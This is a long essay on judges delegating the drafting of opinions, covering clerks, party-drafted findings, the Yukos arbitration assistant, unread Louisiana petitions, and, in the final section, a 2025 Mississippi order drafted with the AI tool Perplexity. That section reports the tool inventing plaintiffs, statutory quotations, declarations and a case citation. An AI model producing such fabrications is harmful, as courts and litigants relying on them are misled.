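A judge's duty to believe the reasons in an opinion may have exceptions. Cohen (2009), in *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons*, argues that legal thinkers now treat the rule of law as inseparable from the idea that officials should give reasons. A duty to give reasons doesn't automatically include a duty to believe them, and in the subtitle of *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), Cohen asks when legal decision makers may lie. Schwartzman makes an exception for a judge who faces a profoundly immoral law and may have to consider subverting it by misstating what it requires.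 He expects such cases to be rare in most constitutional democracies, and the exception would not cover a judge who only wants to save time on a routine opinion.

### Opinions that several judges join

On an appeals court, most of the judges behind an opinion did not write it, even if no clerk was involved. A judge who joins a colleague's opinion adopts someone else's words, much as a judge does when signing a clerk's draft, and courts have long treated this as normal. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), which told Southern officials to obey the Court's rulings against school segregation, all nine justices signed the opinion as joint authors to show their unity. Dane notes that historians who have studied the records say Brennan was mainly responsible for the drafts.

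If a judge may join an opinion that a colleague wrote, then a clerk's draft can't be objectionable merely because someone else wrote it. Unlike a clerk, the colleague is a judge who heard the case and voted, and readers usually know whose opinion the others joined. But joining judges rarely control the draft from the start, and review seems to be the most that anyone expects of them.

Even review can be difficult when judges agree on the result for different reasons. In one of Schwartzman's examples, a judge sees two sufficient grounds for a decision and prefers the one that would extend the law. His two colleagues think that ground is wrong, so he bases the opinion on the other. Schwartzman considers this sincere, since the judge believes what he wrote. Schwartzman rejects the objection that judges should always give what they think is the best reason, because this would rule out principled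 compromise.

If a judge thinks one of the two reasons in his colleagues' opinion is mistaken, he must either ask them to remove it or write a separate opinion himself. In *Lee v. Weisman*, Blackmun's clerk advised him against doing either.

Critics say that a strict rule would produce fractured opinions, weaker precedents and bad feeling among colleagues. Schwartzman answers that they have little evidence for this. The Court was unanimous in both *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) and *Cooper*, yet the South resisted on a massive scale. The Court also kept broad public support after dividing bitterly in *Bush v. Gore*. These are only a few famous cases, and nobody knows how the South would have reacted to a divided Court.

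Judges also bargain over reasons. Drawing on her experience on a federal appeals court, Wald (1995) wrote in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* that a judge who might have dissented in a close case may accept a result she dislikes if the majority drops a rationale she dislikes more. That judge's vote then depends on what the opinion leaves out, and the reasons that remain may not have influenced it.

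Sometimes a panel of judges has no shared reason for its decision. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) begins with Liza, who is deciding whether to put down her book and work on an essay with a co-author. Her motives may be tangled, but it should be possible in principle to make sense of her choice. That may be impossible when a group decides by voting.

Suppose three appeal judges hear the roof case. The first thinks that the owner sued too late but that the clause doesn't cover hidden leaks. The second thinks that she sued in time but that the clause does cover them. The third thinks that she sued in time and that the clause doesn't cover them. The judges vote two to one to dismiss. But two of the three think she sued in time, and two of the three think the clause doesn't cover hidden leaks, so a majority rejects each possible ground for dismissal.

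The two judges who voted to dismiss could write separate opinions, which would leave later courts without a clear rule. Or one could join the other's opinion to form a majority, and the court would then give the owner a reason that two of its three judges believe is wrong.

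## What the judge loses by not writing

Judges sometimes say that a result "won't write." They mean that they voted one way, tried to set out the reasons, and found that the reasons did not support the vote. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather 2008) quotes the appeals judge Alvin Rubin, who thought most judges had had this experience.

Drafting seems to have changed Justice Anthony Kennedy's mind in *Lee v. Weisman*, the school-prayer case. After the first vote, he was assigned a majority opinion allowing the prayer. Some months later he told Justice Blackmun that his draft had come to look wrong. He then wrote for the other side, and his switch reversed the result. Kennedy reportedly left most of his drafting to clerks, so it isn't clear whose writing exposed the problem.

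A judge who reads a clerk's draft carefully and agrees with it passes the review test of adoption. But she may never learn that she would have changed her vote if she had tried to write the opinion herself.

### Where a gap shows itself

In the roof case, the judge votes to dismiss because the owner sued too late. Suppose she now writes the opinion herself. She needs the date when the owner could first have noticed the leak, but the record doesn't contain one. She remembers the rule as a fixed number of years from the end of the work, but the precedent she wants to cite covers only defects that an owner could have seen. When she tries to apply the rule, she can't finish the sentence "The owner could have seen the leak earlier because". If she gets past that, she still has to answer the owner's best argument and state a rule for later cases, and she may notice that her rule would bar claims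 by people who couldn't have known their roofs were faulty.

A clerk told to dismiss the claim will meet the same gaps but can work around each of them. The clerk can tell the story without the missing date, quote the precedent's general statement without the sentence that narrows it, and put a string of citations where a step in the reasoning couldn't be completed. The clerk can also call the owner's argument "without merit" and limit the ruling to the facts of the case, so that nobody has to think about other roofs. Lawyers do this in their briefs every day, and they can do it without making a false statement. The judge then receives a smooth draft and has little reason to suspect that any step was difficult.

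### Posner's case against delegation

Richard Posner, who joined the federal appeals court in Chicago in 1981 and wrote his own opinions, was the best-known critic of delegated drafting. In *The Federal Courts* (1985, revised 1996), he linked the practice to longer opinions and more footnotes. He also warned that lawyers and other judges would rely on opinions less if they stopped believing that opinions expressed judges' own views. In a 1995 article that Oldfather quotes, Posner described how a judge's thinking suffers without writing. He said that reasoning that seemed sound "in the head" can look half-baked on paper, partly because writers reread their words and wonder how an audience will react.

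*Reflections on Judging* (2013), quoted in a Jotwell review, adds an account of the clerk's incentives. A clerk who finds a problem while drafting has usually already advised the judge on the case without noticing it. Posner thought the clerk would be tempted to "paper over the problem" rather than admit this, because the clerk's job was now to defend the vote. The judge may not want to hear about the problem either, for fear of losing face after announcing a vote to colleagues.

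Posner thought judges accepted this arrangement because of their earlier careers. His *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* (2013) describes a typical appeals judge as a lawyer who arrives in early middle age from a firm or a prosecutor's office, where junior lawyers wrote the first drafts. The new judge has been a manager for years, gets almost no training, and continues to have others write first drafts. In remarks reported by Above the Law, Posner added that good clerks make it easier for politicians to appoint weak judges, because they can rely on the clerks to produce decent opinions.

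He reversed the usual roles. He told The Indiana Lawyer that he wrote the first draft, a clerk responded with a memo of criticisms and research, and he then wrote another draft. He readily admitted that some of his clerks had been smarter than he was.

Posner's evidence is largely his own experience, and some of it weakens the case for judges writing their own opinions. As a young clerk at the Supreme Court, he thought Justice William Douglas's opinions were the weakest he saw, although Douglas wrote them himself. Posner blamed Douglas's boredom. In *Sanders*, Posner mistakenly drafted an opinion for the side the justices had voted against, and the draft led justices to change their votes, so a clerk's writing can test a decision too.

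Writing is also a limited test in hard cases, as he described them. He thought that in many of the civil appeals argued before his court, a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side. In those cases, trying to write an opinion won't reveal which result is better. The test should change votes mainly where the law gives a fairly clear answer that the judge at first missed.

### What the psychology adds

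Martin Golding thought only the published reasoning mattered. He compared judges to the chemist August Kekulé, who said he came up with the ring structure of benzene while dozing in front of a fire. How Kekulé got the idea has no bearing on whether the structure is right. If judging works like this, it hardly matters whether the judge or a clerk writes the justification, so long as it is sound.

Oldfather replies that in many cases the decision isn't complete until the justification is. A judge may start with "the defendant wins", narrow this to a particular ground, and then refine the ground, and may have to return to an earlier stage if a problem comes up. If so, a judge who delegates the writing also delegates part of the decision.

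Oldfather turned to psychology to find out whether writing improves decisions. Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished writers who mostly put down what they already know from writers who rework it as they go. In one of their examples, a writer realises that readers won't understand a key term, tries to define it, and discovers that she has no clear idea what it means. She then has to rethink her whole point. Judges describe something close to this when an opinion won't write.

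Some experiments support the judges' intuition. People who talked through the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving discs between pegs one at a time, solved it better than people who worked silently. In three experiments by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates, people who wrote out their thinking were less affected by how a choice was presented. One such effect is that people tend to keep extra insurance if it comes as part of a package but don't add it for a separate fee, even when the total price is the same.

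In other experiments, putting thoughts into words made people perform worse at some tasks, an effect the psychologist Jonathan Schooler called "verbal overshadowing". People who described faces became worse at recognising them, apparently because they concentrated on features that were easy to name. People who explained their thinking also solved fewer puzzles that required sudden insight, although their performance on logic puzzles didn't change.

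In two studies, Sieck and colleagues asked people to judge whether stories were analogous. Those who had to justify their answers in writing paid more attention to superficial similarities and less to the underlying structure. This is the result that should worry lawyers most, because judges make a similar comparison whenever they ask whether a precedent covers a new case.

Oldfather therefore divides decisions into three groups, with different consequences for clerks:

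| Type of decision | Effect of writing | Who should write |
|---|---|---|
| The law is clear and easy to apply | None | A clerk can, and should speak up if the result can't be justified |
| The answer depends on working through legal reasoning | Improves the decision | The judge |
| The answer depends on many facts that are hard to put into words | May make the decision worse | The judge might only list the factors considered |

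But a judge often can't tell which group a case belongs to before trying to write the opinion, because a case that looked easy at first may seem harder halfway through.

None of these experiments tested judges writing opinions. The participants worked on short problems, and for most of these researchers could check which answers were better, while lawyers may never agree on the right answer to a disputed point of law. Experts also seem to suffer less from verbal overshadowing than novices, and writing leaves more time to reconsider than speaking. Oldfather himself calls the research on written justification "exceptionally thin".

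Oldfather's advice on fact-heavy decisions has since lost some of its support. It relied partly on Ap Dijksterhuis's theory that people make complex choices better if they absorb the information and then think about something else. A large 2015 replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage.

A judge who delegates the writing still edits the draft. For the debate about clerks, the biggest gap is that no experiment compared writing a text with editing someone else's. The experiments compared people who explained their thinking with people who did not. Oldfather suspects that editing disciplines a judge's thinking less than writing does, but leaves the question open.

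### Courts as bureaucracies

Two law professors made a broader complaint in the early 1980s, when courts were hiring many more staff. One of them, Joseph Vining, argued in 1981 that lawyers read opinions closely because they assume a person meant the words. If an office produces the text, and nobody in it quite means every sentence, studying the wording so carefully makes little sense.

Owen Fiss, in "The Bureaucratization of the Judiciary" (1983), was more concerned with responsibility and borrowed Hannah Arendt's description of bureaucracy as rule by nobody. For Fiss, judges have authority because they listen to people's grievances and take personal responsibility for answering them. As staff do more of the work, responsibility may become so widely shared that no one really bears it. Fiss's objection would apply even if every opinion were correct, whereas Posner worried mainly that delegated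 opinions would be worse.

Harry Edwards, who had recently become a federal appeals judge in Washington, replied to Vining in 1981 that judges remained in charge of their chambers and their decisions. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody is responsible when the drafter is a law clerk, who answers to one judge, but it is less convincing for staff attorneys, who don't. It also does little to address Posner's concern, because a judge can be in charge and still not know about a problem the clerk left out of the draft.

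### What can be said for delegation

A clerk who finds that a result can't be justified can tell the judge, and judges can make this more likely. Posner told his clerks to call him by his first name and to be as direct with him as they liked, "brutally so" if necessary. A judge could also ask for a memo on the weakest step in every draft, so that a clerk would not have to volunteer bad news. And a clerk who did not advise on the case before the vote would have no earlier mistake to hide.

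Editing can be serious thinking too. Part of the benefit Posner described comes from rereading the words with some detachment, which may be easier for an editor than for the author. If Milton Shadur edited as closely as he said, he would probably have found most of the gaps in the roof opinion. But an editor starts from someone else's choices. A judge would more easily notice the missing date when writing a sentence that needs it than when editing a sentence the clerk wrote to avoid it.

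A judge may also test reasons better by arguing with a clerk than by working alone. SCOTUSblog defended delegation by comparing chambers to law firms, where lawyers work in teams that "develop and critique alternative analyses" and senior lawyers save their time for what only they can do. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a firm's team tries to build the best case for a client, and a clerk who treats the judge's vote as the client's position will do what Posner feared. Teamwork tests reasons better if it happens before the vote, or if someone on the team has the job of attacking the draft, as Posner's clerks did.

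Judges also delegate opinions because of their workload. Oldfather reports that new cases in the federal appeals courts rose from 3,899 in 1960 to 60,661 in 2003, and Congress did not increase the number of judges nearly as fast. But workload is a better excuse for delegating unpublished opinions than published ones. Posner published more than 2,800 opinions in about 32 years, or nearly 90 a year, over four times the annual number Kozinski reported for each judge on his own court. Posner was exceptionally fast, but most judges could probably write some of their published opinions themselves, even if they could hardly write all the unpublished ones too.

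### Which judges write, and whether it matters

Few judges write their own opinions. Above the Law's *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* (2016) cites a study estimating that as many as 95 percent of federal judges delegate drafting. The lawyer William Domnarski, in an op-ed described in ABA Journal's *Federal Appeals Judges Should Stop Outsourcing Their Opinions, Op-Ed Says*, named four appeals judges who almost always wrote their own: Posner, Frank Easterbrook, Diane Wood and Michael Boudin. He urged other appeals judges to do the same.

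Choi and Gulati (2005), in *Which Judges Write Their Opinions (and Should We Care)?*, tried to measure which judges write their own opinions instead of relying on reputation. They informally asked several sitting judges which judges did so, and picked three with that reputation. On a random sample of opinions that active appeals judges issued from 1998 to 2000, standard tests such as file compression failed to rank the three near the top, partly because the tests didn't separate a judge's style from the subject of the case. Choi and Gulati then designed tests meant to allow for subject matter, and these did pick out the three judges.

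That is encouraging, but three judges is a small sample, and Choi and Gulati developed the new tests after seeing the standard ones fail, so the tests might do worse on other judges. The results also depend on the three judges' reputations being accurate.

Choi and Gulati thought that knowing who wrote an opinion would help in deciding which judges to promote, how to divide the courts' resources, and where law students should apply for clerkships. These are good reasons to want to know how much of an opinion is the judge's work, but they don't show that judges who write reach better decisions.

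### How to test the claim

The direct evidence that writing changes judges' decisions is mostly judges' own accounts, along with a few cases like *Lee v. Weisman*. Judges remember when they couldn't write an opinion that supported their decision, but have no reason to remember the many opinions they wrote easily. They also can't know how often editing a clerk's draft would have exposed the same flaw in their reasoning. Comparing judges who write their own opinions with judges who don't would not show whether writing changes decisions, since judges who choose to write probably differ in other ways.

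An experiment could avoid both problems. Judges would read the papers in a made-up appeal and record a provisional vote. The researchers would then randomly assign some judges to write the opinion and others to edit a clerk's draft supporting their vote. A third group would spend the same time rereading the papers, to show whether any benefit came simply from taking longer. All the judges would then vote again and state the ground for their decision.

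If the experiment measured only votes, and 5% of editors and 10% of writers changed theirs, researchers would need about 430 judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The federal appeals courts don't have nearly that many. It would be more practical to plant a flaw in the case, such as a precedent that doesn't support the obvious result, and count how many judges notice it. If 30% of editors and 60% of writers noticed it, about 40 judges in each group would be enough.

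A court could also run an experiment on real cases by randomly choosing whether the judge or a clerk writes the first draft of each opinion. Comparing the two sets of cases for each judge would show whether writing changes the legal ground more often than the vote. The court could also instruct some clerks to defend the result and others to report any doubts. This would help show how much of the loss comes from delegation and how much from telling the clerk that the decision is final.

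## Rulings copied from a party, written by an assistant or never read by a judge

Courts almost never ask how carefully a judge read a clerk's draft. They are more willing to ask when the winning side's lawyers or an arbitrator's assistant wrote the text, or when court staff wrote rulings that judges signed unread. The losing party in these cases may have evidence that is seldom available when a clerk wrote the draft, such as a brief that matches the ruling word for word. The decisions below best show how much the law requires beyond a signature.

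### When the winner writes the ruling

An American federal judge who tries a case without a jury has to publish findings of fact, a statement of what the judge concludes happened. Many judges ask the lawyers to draft these findings. *Unoriginal Sin*, a law review article on judicial plagiarism, says that asking for drafts and adopting the winner's are both widespread, and that the practice helps busy courts move cases along.

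Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, applied in 1975 to run recreation programmes for Bessemer City, North Carolina. A committee of four men and one woman gave the job to a 24-year-old man, and only the woman voted for Anderson. She sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum saying that she had won and why, and asked her lawyers to draft more detailed findings consistent with it. The city filed a 15-page response to the draft. According to the U.S. District Court's opinion in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, NC*, the judge then reviewed the transcript, the exhibits and both sides' proposals, and issued findings that differed considerably from the draft.

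A federal appeals court thought this procedure justified extra suspicion, and it overturned the finding of discrimination. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). Justice Byron White criticised judges who copy the winner's draft word for word, and warned that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But he wrote that even copied findings "are those of the court", so an appeals court may set them aside only if they are "clearly erroneous". Under that standard, appeals judges must be firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake, and can't reverse just because they would have weighed the evidence differently.

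This general rule is the authority test, under which findings belong to the judge who issued them. White hardly needed it, because the judge in Anderson had done much more than issue the findings. The judge had fixed the essential findings before the lawyers started drafting, which meets the control test. The judge had also heard the city's objections and reworked the draft, which was good evidence of review. White saw no reason to doubt that the findings were "the judge's own considered conclusions."

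One of the disputed findings shows why appeal courts care who made a finding. Anderson testified that the committee had asked her, and none of the men, how her spouse felt about the job. The woman on the committee confirmed this, but recalled commenting to the successful candidate about his "new bride". The trial judge found that the comment was a joke. The Supreme Court accepted that finding partly because the woman's tone of voice when she testified might have shown whether she had been joking, and a transcript doesn't record tone. Deferring for that reason makes sense only if the judge listened to the testimony and made the finding himself. Anderson's lawyers heard the same testimony, but their job was to win her case.

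### A death sentence and 21 uncorrected errors

A Georgia jury sentenced Lawrence Jefferson to death in 1986 for killing a co-worker. When Jefferson was two, a car had run over his head. Before the trial, psychologist Gary Dudley recommended testing him for brain damage, but his lawyers never arranged it. Jefferson later argued in state court that they had failed him. One of the lawyers testified that Dudley had told him further testing might be a waste of time. Dudley denied this in an affidavit, so Jefferson's claim depended heavily on which of them the judge believed.

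The judge, Joseph Newton, had never handled this kind of challenge to a death sentence. After the hearing he told a law clerk to call the state's lawyer and ask her to draft an order rejecting Jefferson's claim. Jefferson's lawyers learned of the call only when she sent them a copy of her draft, which accepted the trial lawyer's account of the conversation with Dudley. They asked Newton to withdraw from the case, and he refused. Two days later he signed the draft, changing only the concluding sentence and the date.

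Jefferson has since identified 21 errors that Newton left in the order, and the federal appeals court listed them in *Lawrence Jefferson v. GDCP Warden* (2019). The first page has "aggravated batty" instead of "aggravated battery". More seriously, the order discusses and rejects an affidavit from a lawyer, Michael Hauptman. There was no such affidavit in the case, and nobody had ever contacted Hauptman about it.

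Georgia's highest court acknowledged the copying and the missing witness but upheld the order in 1993. When Jefferson turned to the federal courts, they generally had to presume that the state court's findings were correct. In 2009 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled against him, relying heavily on the finding about what Dudley had said.

The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010). It explained that it had never considered whether copying was lawful in three situations:

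- the judge privately asks one side for the findings,
- the other side gets no chance to criticise them or offer its own, or
- the findings contain signs that the judge may not have read them.

The Court did not decide whether Newton's order failed on any of these grounds. It left the lower courts to determine what had happened and whether the presumption still applied to the findings.

By then Newton had died, so the lawyers and the law clerk gave evidence about a telephone call from 1992. The clerk did not remember seeing the draft order, and the state's lawyer recalled no instructions about what to put in it. In 2019 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit concluded that Newton had given the lawyer no guidance, even on which witnesses to believe, and had apparently not reviewed the draft before signing it. The court refused to defer to the findings. A federal judge had meanwhile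 heard the witnesses again and ruled for Jefferson, and the appeals court agreed that he was entitled to a new sentencing hearing.

The same court that rejected Jefferson's claim in 2009 accepted it ten years later, once the findings no longer came from his opponent. The new hearings also produced fresh evidence, and one judge had thought in 2009 that Jefferson should win even on the state's version of the facts. Still, the 2009 decision relied so heavily on the copied findings that they probably delayed his win by a decade.

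Newton's signature alone made the order a ruling, and the Georgia courts enforced it. A federal court did not defer to it because it found no evidence that Newton had controlled the drafting or reviewed the draft.

*The Problem of Rubber Stamping in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (Steiker, Marcus and Posel, 2018) examined 191 disputed death-penalty cases in Harris County, Texas. Judges adopted the prosecutors' proposed findings word for word in 96% of them, according to a summary by the Death Penalty Information Center. Of the 40 judges for whom there was reliable data, 34 had accepted everything the prosecutors proposed in every case. Some signed less than a day after receiving the draft.

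In 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by Doyle Lee Hamm, an Alabama prisoner. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the state attorney general's office had written the 89-page order against him, and a federal court had considered itself bound by the order's findings. Jefferson was also lucky in his timing, because he filed his federal petition on April 23, 1996, one day before a stricter statute removed the list of exceptions he later relied on.

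### Copying 321 of 368 paragraphs

The Supreme Court of Canada has said more explicitly when copying invalidates a decision. Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage at birth after his mother's uterus ruptured during labour, and the family sued for negligence. After a 30-day trial, Justice Groves of the British Columbia Supreme Court found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable and awarded $4 million.

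Of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons, the judge copied 321 (87%) almost word for word from the family's closing submissions without saying so. According to York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013), he wrote 40 of the others in his own words.

The province's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial in 2011. According to Turnham (2011) in *Case Law Update*, the majority held that the reasons could not be taken to represent the judge's own analysis, because copying so much was itself strong evidence that he had not worked through the case independently.

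In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. It presumed that judges do their duty, so anyone who says otherwise must prove it. Copying is not enough proof by itself, even when the judge hides the source. The challenger must show that a reasonable person who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently. Groves had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them. The Court preferred that judges use their own words, but did not require it.

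This is the review test, with the burden of proof on the losing side. The Court did not require control, since the family's lawyers had supplied most of the reasoning before Groves decided anything. It could also be more lenient with Groves than the American courts were with Newton, because closing submissions are part of the open argument and the defendants could answer them, whereas Newton never invited Jefferson's lawyers to answer the state's draft.

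The Court then reviewed the copied reasoning and found much of it wrong. It upheld the finding against one doctor, who had not properly informed Eric's mother of the risks, but cleared the other defendants because the case against them had serious gaps. The Court corrected these mistakes through ordinary appellate review, not through the challenge to the copying.

### The assistant in the Yukos arbitration

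In arbitration, the parties take their dispute to private individuals instead of a court, and usually help choose them. The arbitrators' decision, called an award, binds the parties much as a court's judgment would. Parties often choose arbitrators for their personal experience and judgment, so they have an unusually good reason to object if someone else does the work.

In July 2014 three arbitrators sitting in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. They found that Russia had taken measures equivalent to expropriating the shareholders' investment (Galagan and Živković, *The Challenge of the Yukos Award*, 2015). In January 2015 Russia asked a Dutch court to annul the awards. It argued, among other grounds, that Martin Valasek, the assistant to the tribunal's chairman, had done work that the arbitrators had to do themselves.

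Russia's first evidence was Valasek's time sheet. He had worked 3,006 hours on the case, 40% to 70% more than each arbitrator, and 2,625 of those hours came during the main hearing and the drafting, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog. Two other staff members were already handling the administration. The tribunal refused to break down his hours, saying its deliberations were confidential.

Russia then commissioned a stylometric report from the linguist Carole Chaski. According to *The Fourth Man* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2017), she concluded with over 95% certainty that Valasek had written about 70% of the three most important chapters. Her estimates were 79% for the chapter on preliminary objections, 65% for liability and 71% for damages.

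Russia's lawyers alleged that Valasek had also taken part in deliberating and in formulating the grounds, but a study of his wording could not establish this.

The case went through five Dutch rulings, and the assistant's role mattered in only some of them.

| Date | Court | Result for the awards | Ruling on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20, 2016 | Hague District Court | Annulled, because there was no valid agreement to arbitrate | None |
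| February 18, 2020 | Hague Court of Appeal | Reinstated | No breach of the arbitrators' duty |
| November 5, 2021 | Supreme Court | Sent back to decide an allegation of fraud by the shareholders | Left the 2020 ruling in place |
| February 13, 2024 | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Upheld; fraud allegation rejected | No longer in dispute |
| October 17, 2025 | Supreme Court | Upheld; Russia's last appeal rejected | No longer in dispute |

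The District Court annulled the Yukos awards for another reason, so it did not need to rule on the role of Valasek, the tribunal's assistant, as Aceris Law's *The Role of the Arbitral Tribunal Assistant in the Yukos Awards* (2016) explains. Quadrant Chambers' *In search of certainty* describes how the Court of Appeal overturned that decision. The Court of Appeal was prepared to assume that Valasek had drafted substantial parts of the awards, but it found no breach because arbitrators may use an assistant's draft if they make the decisions themselves and take responsibility for the text.

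The Public Attorney's Office at the Supreme Court (2021), which independently advises the Dutch Supreme Court, also considered the assistant's position and recommended rejecting Russia's appeal. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) reopened only the question of fraud. By the time the Dutch litigation ended, the shareholders were also trying to enforce the awards abroad. In March 2026 they were before the High Court of England and Wales in *Hulley Enterprises Ltd v. The Russian Federation* (2026).

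The Dutch courts in effect applied the authority test and presumed that the arbitrators had reviewed the drafts. That presumption is very hard to rebut. Russia could measure Valasek's hours and analyse his prose, but what the arbitrators did with his drafts was part of deliberations they were entitled to keep secret. The result is reasonable if parties expect arbitrators to have drafting help, which is almost inevitable in large cases. It is less satisfying for a party that was never told how much the assistant would draft.

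### Petitions that no judge read

On May 21, 2007, Jerrold Peterson shot himself in his office at Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, a state court near New Orleans. Peterson, the court's director of central staff, had sent its eight judges a letter, which The Marshall Project's *His Appeal in Louisiana Was a Sham Proceeding* (2019) quotes. He wrote that for probably the past ten years, no judge had reviewed any criminal petition from a prisoner without a lawyer. He confessed that he had prepared the rulings himself and that a judge had signed them "without so much as a glance at the application."

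The state constitution required the court to sit in panels of at least three judges and a majority to agree on each ruling. The practice went back further than Peterson's ten years, to February 1994, according to a news report quoted in MetaFilter's *It is not a heroic tale. It is about New Orleans* (2019). Peterson also told the state's Judiciary Commission that the chief judge, Edward Dufresne, had instructed him to deny every appeal that a lawyer had not prepared. Reason's *Scandal in Louisiana's Criminal Courts* reports that Peterson had handled about 2,400 such cases. One came from a man named Brown, who claimed that a DNA test would prove his innocence.

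The Louisiana Supreme Court responded in *State v. Cordero* in October 2008. Sandra Cordero had asked the appeals court to review a 2001 ruling against her, and the order rejecting her request carried three judges' names. She argued that the appeals court's internal procedures had deprived her of any real review. The Supreme Court sent her petition, and others like it, back for judges to consider.

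But it sent them back to the same court, where five of the eight judges were to review them under procedures the court had proposed. Justice Weimer dissented from this part of the remedy and wanted judges from elsewhere. The review covered about 300 petitions, roughly an eighth of the number Peterson had handled. Judges who found merit in a petition would also have been admitting that their own court had wrongly turned the prisoner away.

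One of these prisoners, Louie Schexnayder, later took his case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which declined to hear it in December 2019. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately about the 13-year policy. ABA Journal's *Sotomayor voices concerns in case stemming from court staffer's suicide note* describes her concerns, including that the review was done by judges of the same court that had dismissed the petitions. ProPublica later reported that the claims of hundreds, and perhaps thousands, of prisoners went unread. Most of the prisoners were Black, and all the judges responsible were white.

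If Peterson's account is right, these rulings failed every test of adoption except perhaps authority. Even authority is doubtful, because although a judge signed each ruling, the constitution gave the power to decide to a majority of a panel. Dufresne's alleged instruction settled every case before the prisoner had filed, so nothing in a petition could have changed the result. The instruction therefore did not amount to control, even though it settled the result before the drafting began.

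### How close this comes to ordinary clerk drafting

Valasek's position was the most like a law clerk's. He worked for the chairman and had no known stake in who won, and the complaint about his drafting failed. Georgia's lawyer had a client. A judge can read an advocate's draft closely and still miss the evidence it leaves out, so review protects less when the drafter wants a particular result. The best safeguard is to let the opponent attack the draft first, as the judge did in *Anderson*. Clerks may want to defend their own earlier advice, or may have political sympathies, but they don't owe either party loyalty, so a court can reasonably let a judge adopt a clerk's draft without showing it to the parties.

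Newton's failure is closer to what can happen in a judge's chambers. He had held a two-day hearing and decided who should win, as most judges have before a clerk starts writing. But he apparently let the opposing lawyer settle which witness was telling the truth, and adopted her answer without checking it. A judge who only glances at a clerk's draft exercises no more independent judgment about its reasons than Newton did, and the losing party's only protection is then the clerk's neutrality. Newton could have provided that protection but didn't, even though the law clerk who made the telephone call had read the hearing transcript and could have drafted the order himself.

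The Louisiana petitions differ from clerk drafting in a more basic way, because no judge had decided them. Judges who dispose of routine federal appeals in minutes still consider whether the result is right, so a strong appeal has some chance of success.

These situations can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Peterson's rulings came to light because he confessed. Spelling mistakes and a reference to an affidavit that didn't exist exposed Newton's order, but a competent clerk would have removed both. The order would then have looked as if a judge had read it, and Jefferson would have had much less evidence to show the federal courts.

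## Orders drafted with AI in judges' chambers

Judge Newton's order in Jefferson's case discussed an affidavit that nobody had written. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, issued an order that cited declarations (signed statements used as evidence) from four people who may not exist. This time a law clerk in the judge's chambers had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds.

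### The Mississippi restraining order

*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* concerns House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and several organisations sued in June 2025, arguing that the law was vague and violated their freedom of speech. On July 20 Wingate signed a temporary restraining order, which stops officials from enforcing a law until the court can hold a fuller hearing.

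Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, describes the errors that an appeals court later found in the order. They affected different parts of the ruling:

| Error in the order | What it concerned |
|---|---|
| It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, and two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them | Who was in the case |
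| It quoted four phrases, including "critical race theory", that the law does not contain | What the law prohibits |
| It stated without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programmes | Whether the law was doing harm |
| It cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record | The evidence for the ruling |

The state pointed out the errors on July 22, and the plaintiffs did not oppose a correction. The next day Wingate removed the order from the court's public list of filings and substituted a corrected version dated July 20. But the new version still cited a nonexistent 1974 appeals court decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Within days, the reporters Vance and Bose (2025) wrote in *AI ruling?* that they could not find the case.

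The state then asked Wingate to explain what had happened and to restore the original. Its lawyers argued that the appeals court would need a complete record, according to *Did federal judge use AI to write order?* (Vance and Bose, 2025). Wingate refused on August 1, calling the errors "clerical". Later that month, after a hearing, he granted a preliminary injunction meant to block the law until the case ended. He wrote in the injunction that he had found the law at odds with the First Amendment "upon proof" (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, *Order*, 2025).

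Judge Wingate explained the errors only in October, after Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask whether AI had been involved. In his reply, Wingate (2025) said the clerk had used Perplexity to gather public information from the docket for an early draft, which someone then posted by mistake before the chambers' usual review. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said he had taken action over the clerk's conduct.

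Wingate also wrote that he had called the mistakes "clerical" because they came from a failure to check information and were not errors in "core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment on the merits." He was claiming that his decision was sound even though the document explaining it contained many fabrications.

That is believable for the wrong names, because a judge can decide that a law is probably unconstitutional without knowing exactly which groups have sued. It is much less believable for the quotations. The plaintiffs argued that the law's wording was too vague, and a judge can hardly assess that wording from phrases the law doesn't contain. The supposed cancellations also mattered, because a plaintiff seeking a restraining order must show that waiting would cause serious harm. Wingate may have had other grounds on both points, but readers of the July 20 order could not tell which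 of its grounds were his.

A draft posted too early would explain the first order. But the state then warned him about the errors, and his account doesn't explain why the version he issued three days after the first still included a nonexistent case. He also did not say whether he had read the first order before it appeared under his name. If he hadn't, the order passed only the authority test of adoption, which a signature satisfies.

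### Whether the inventions affected the decision

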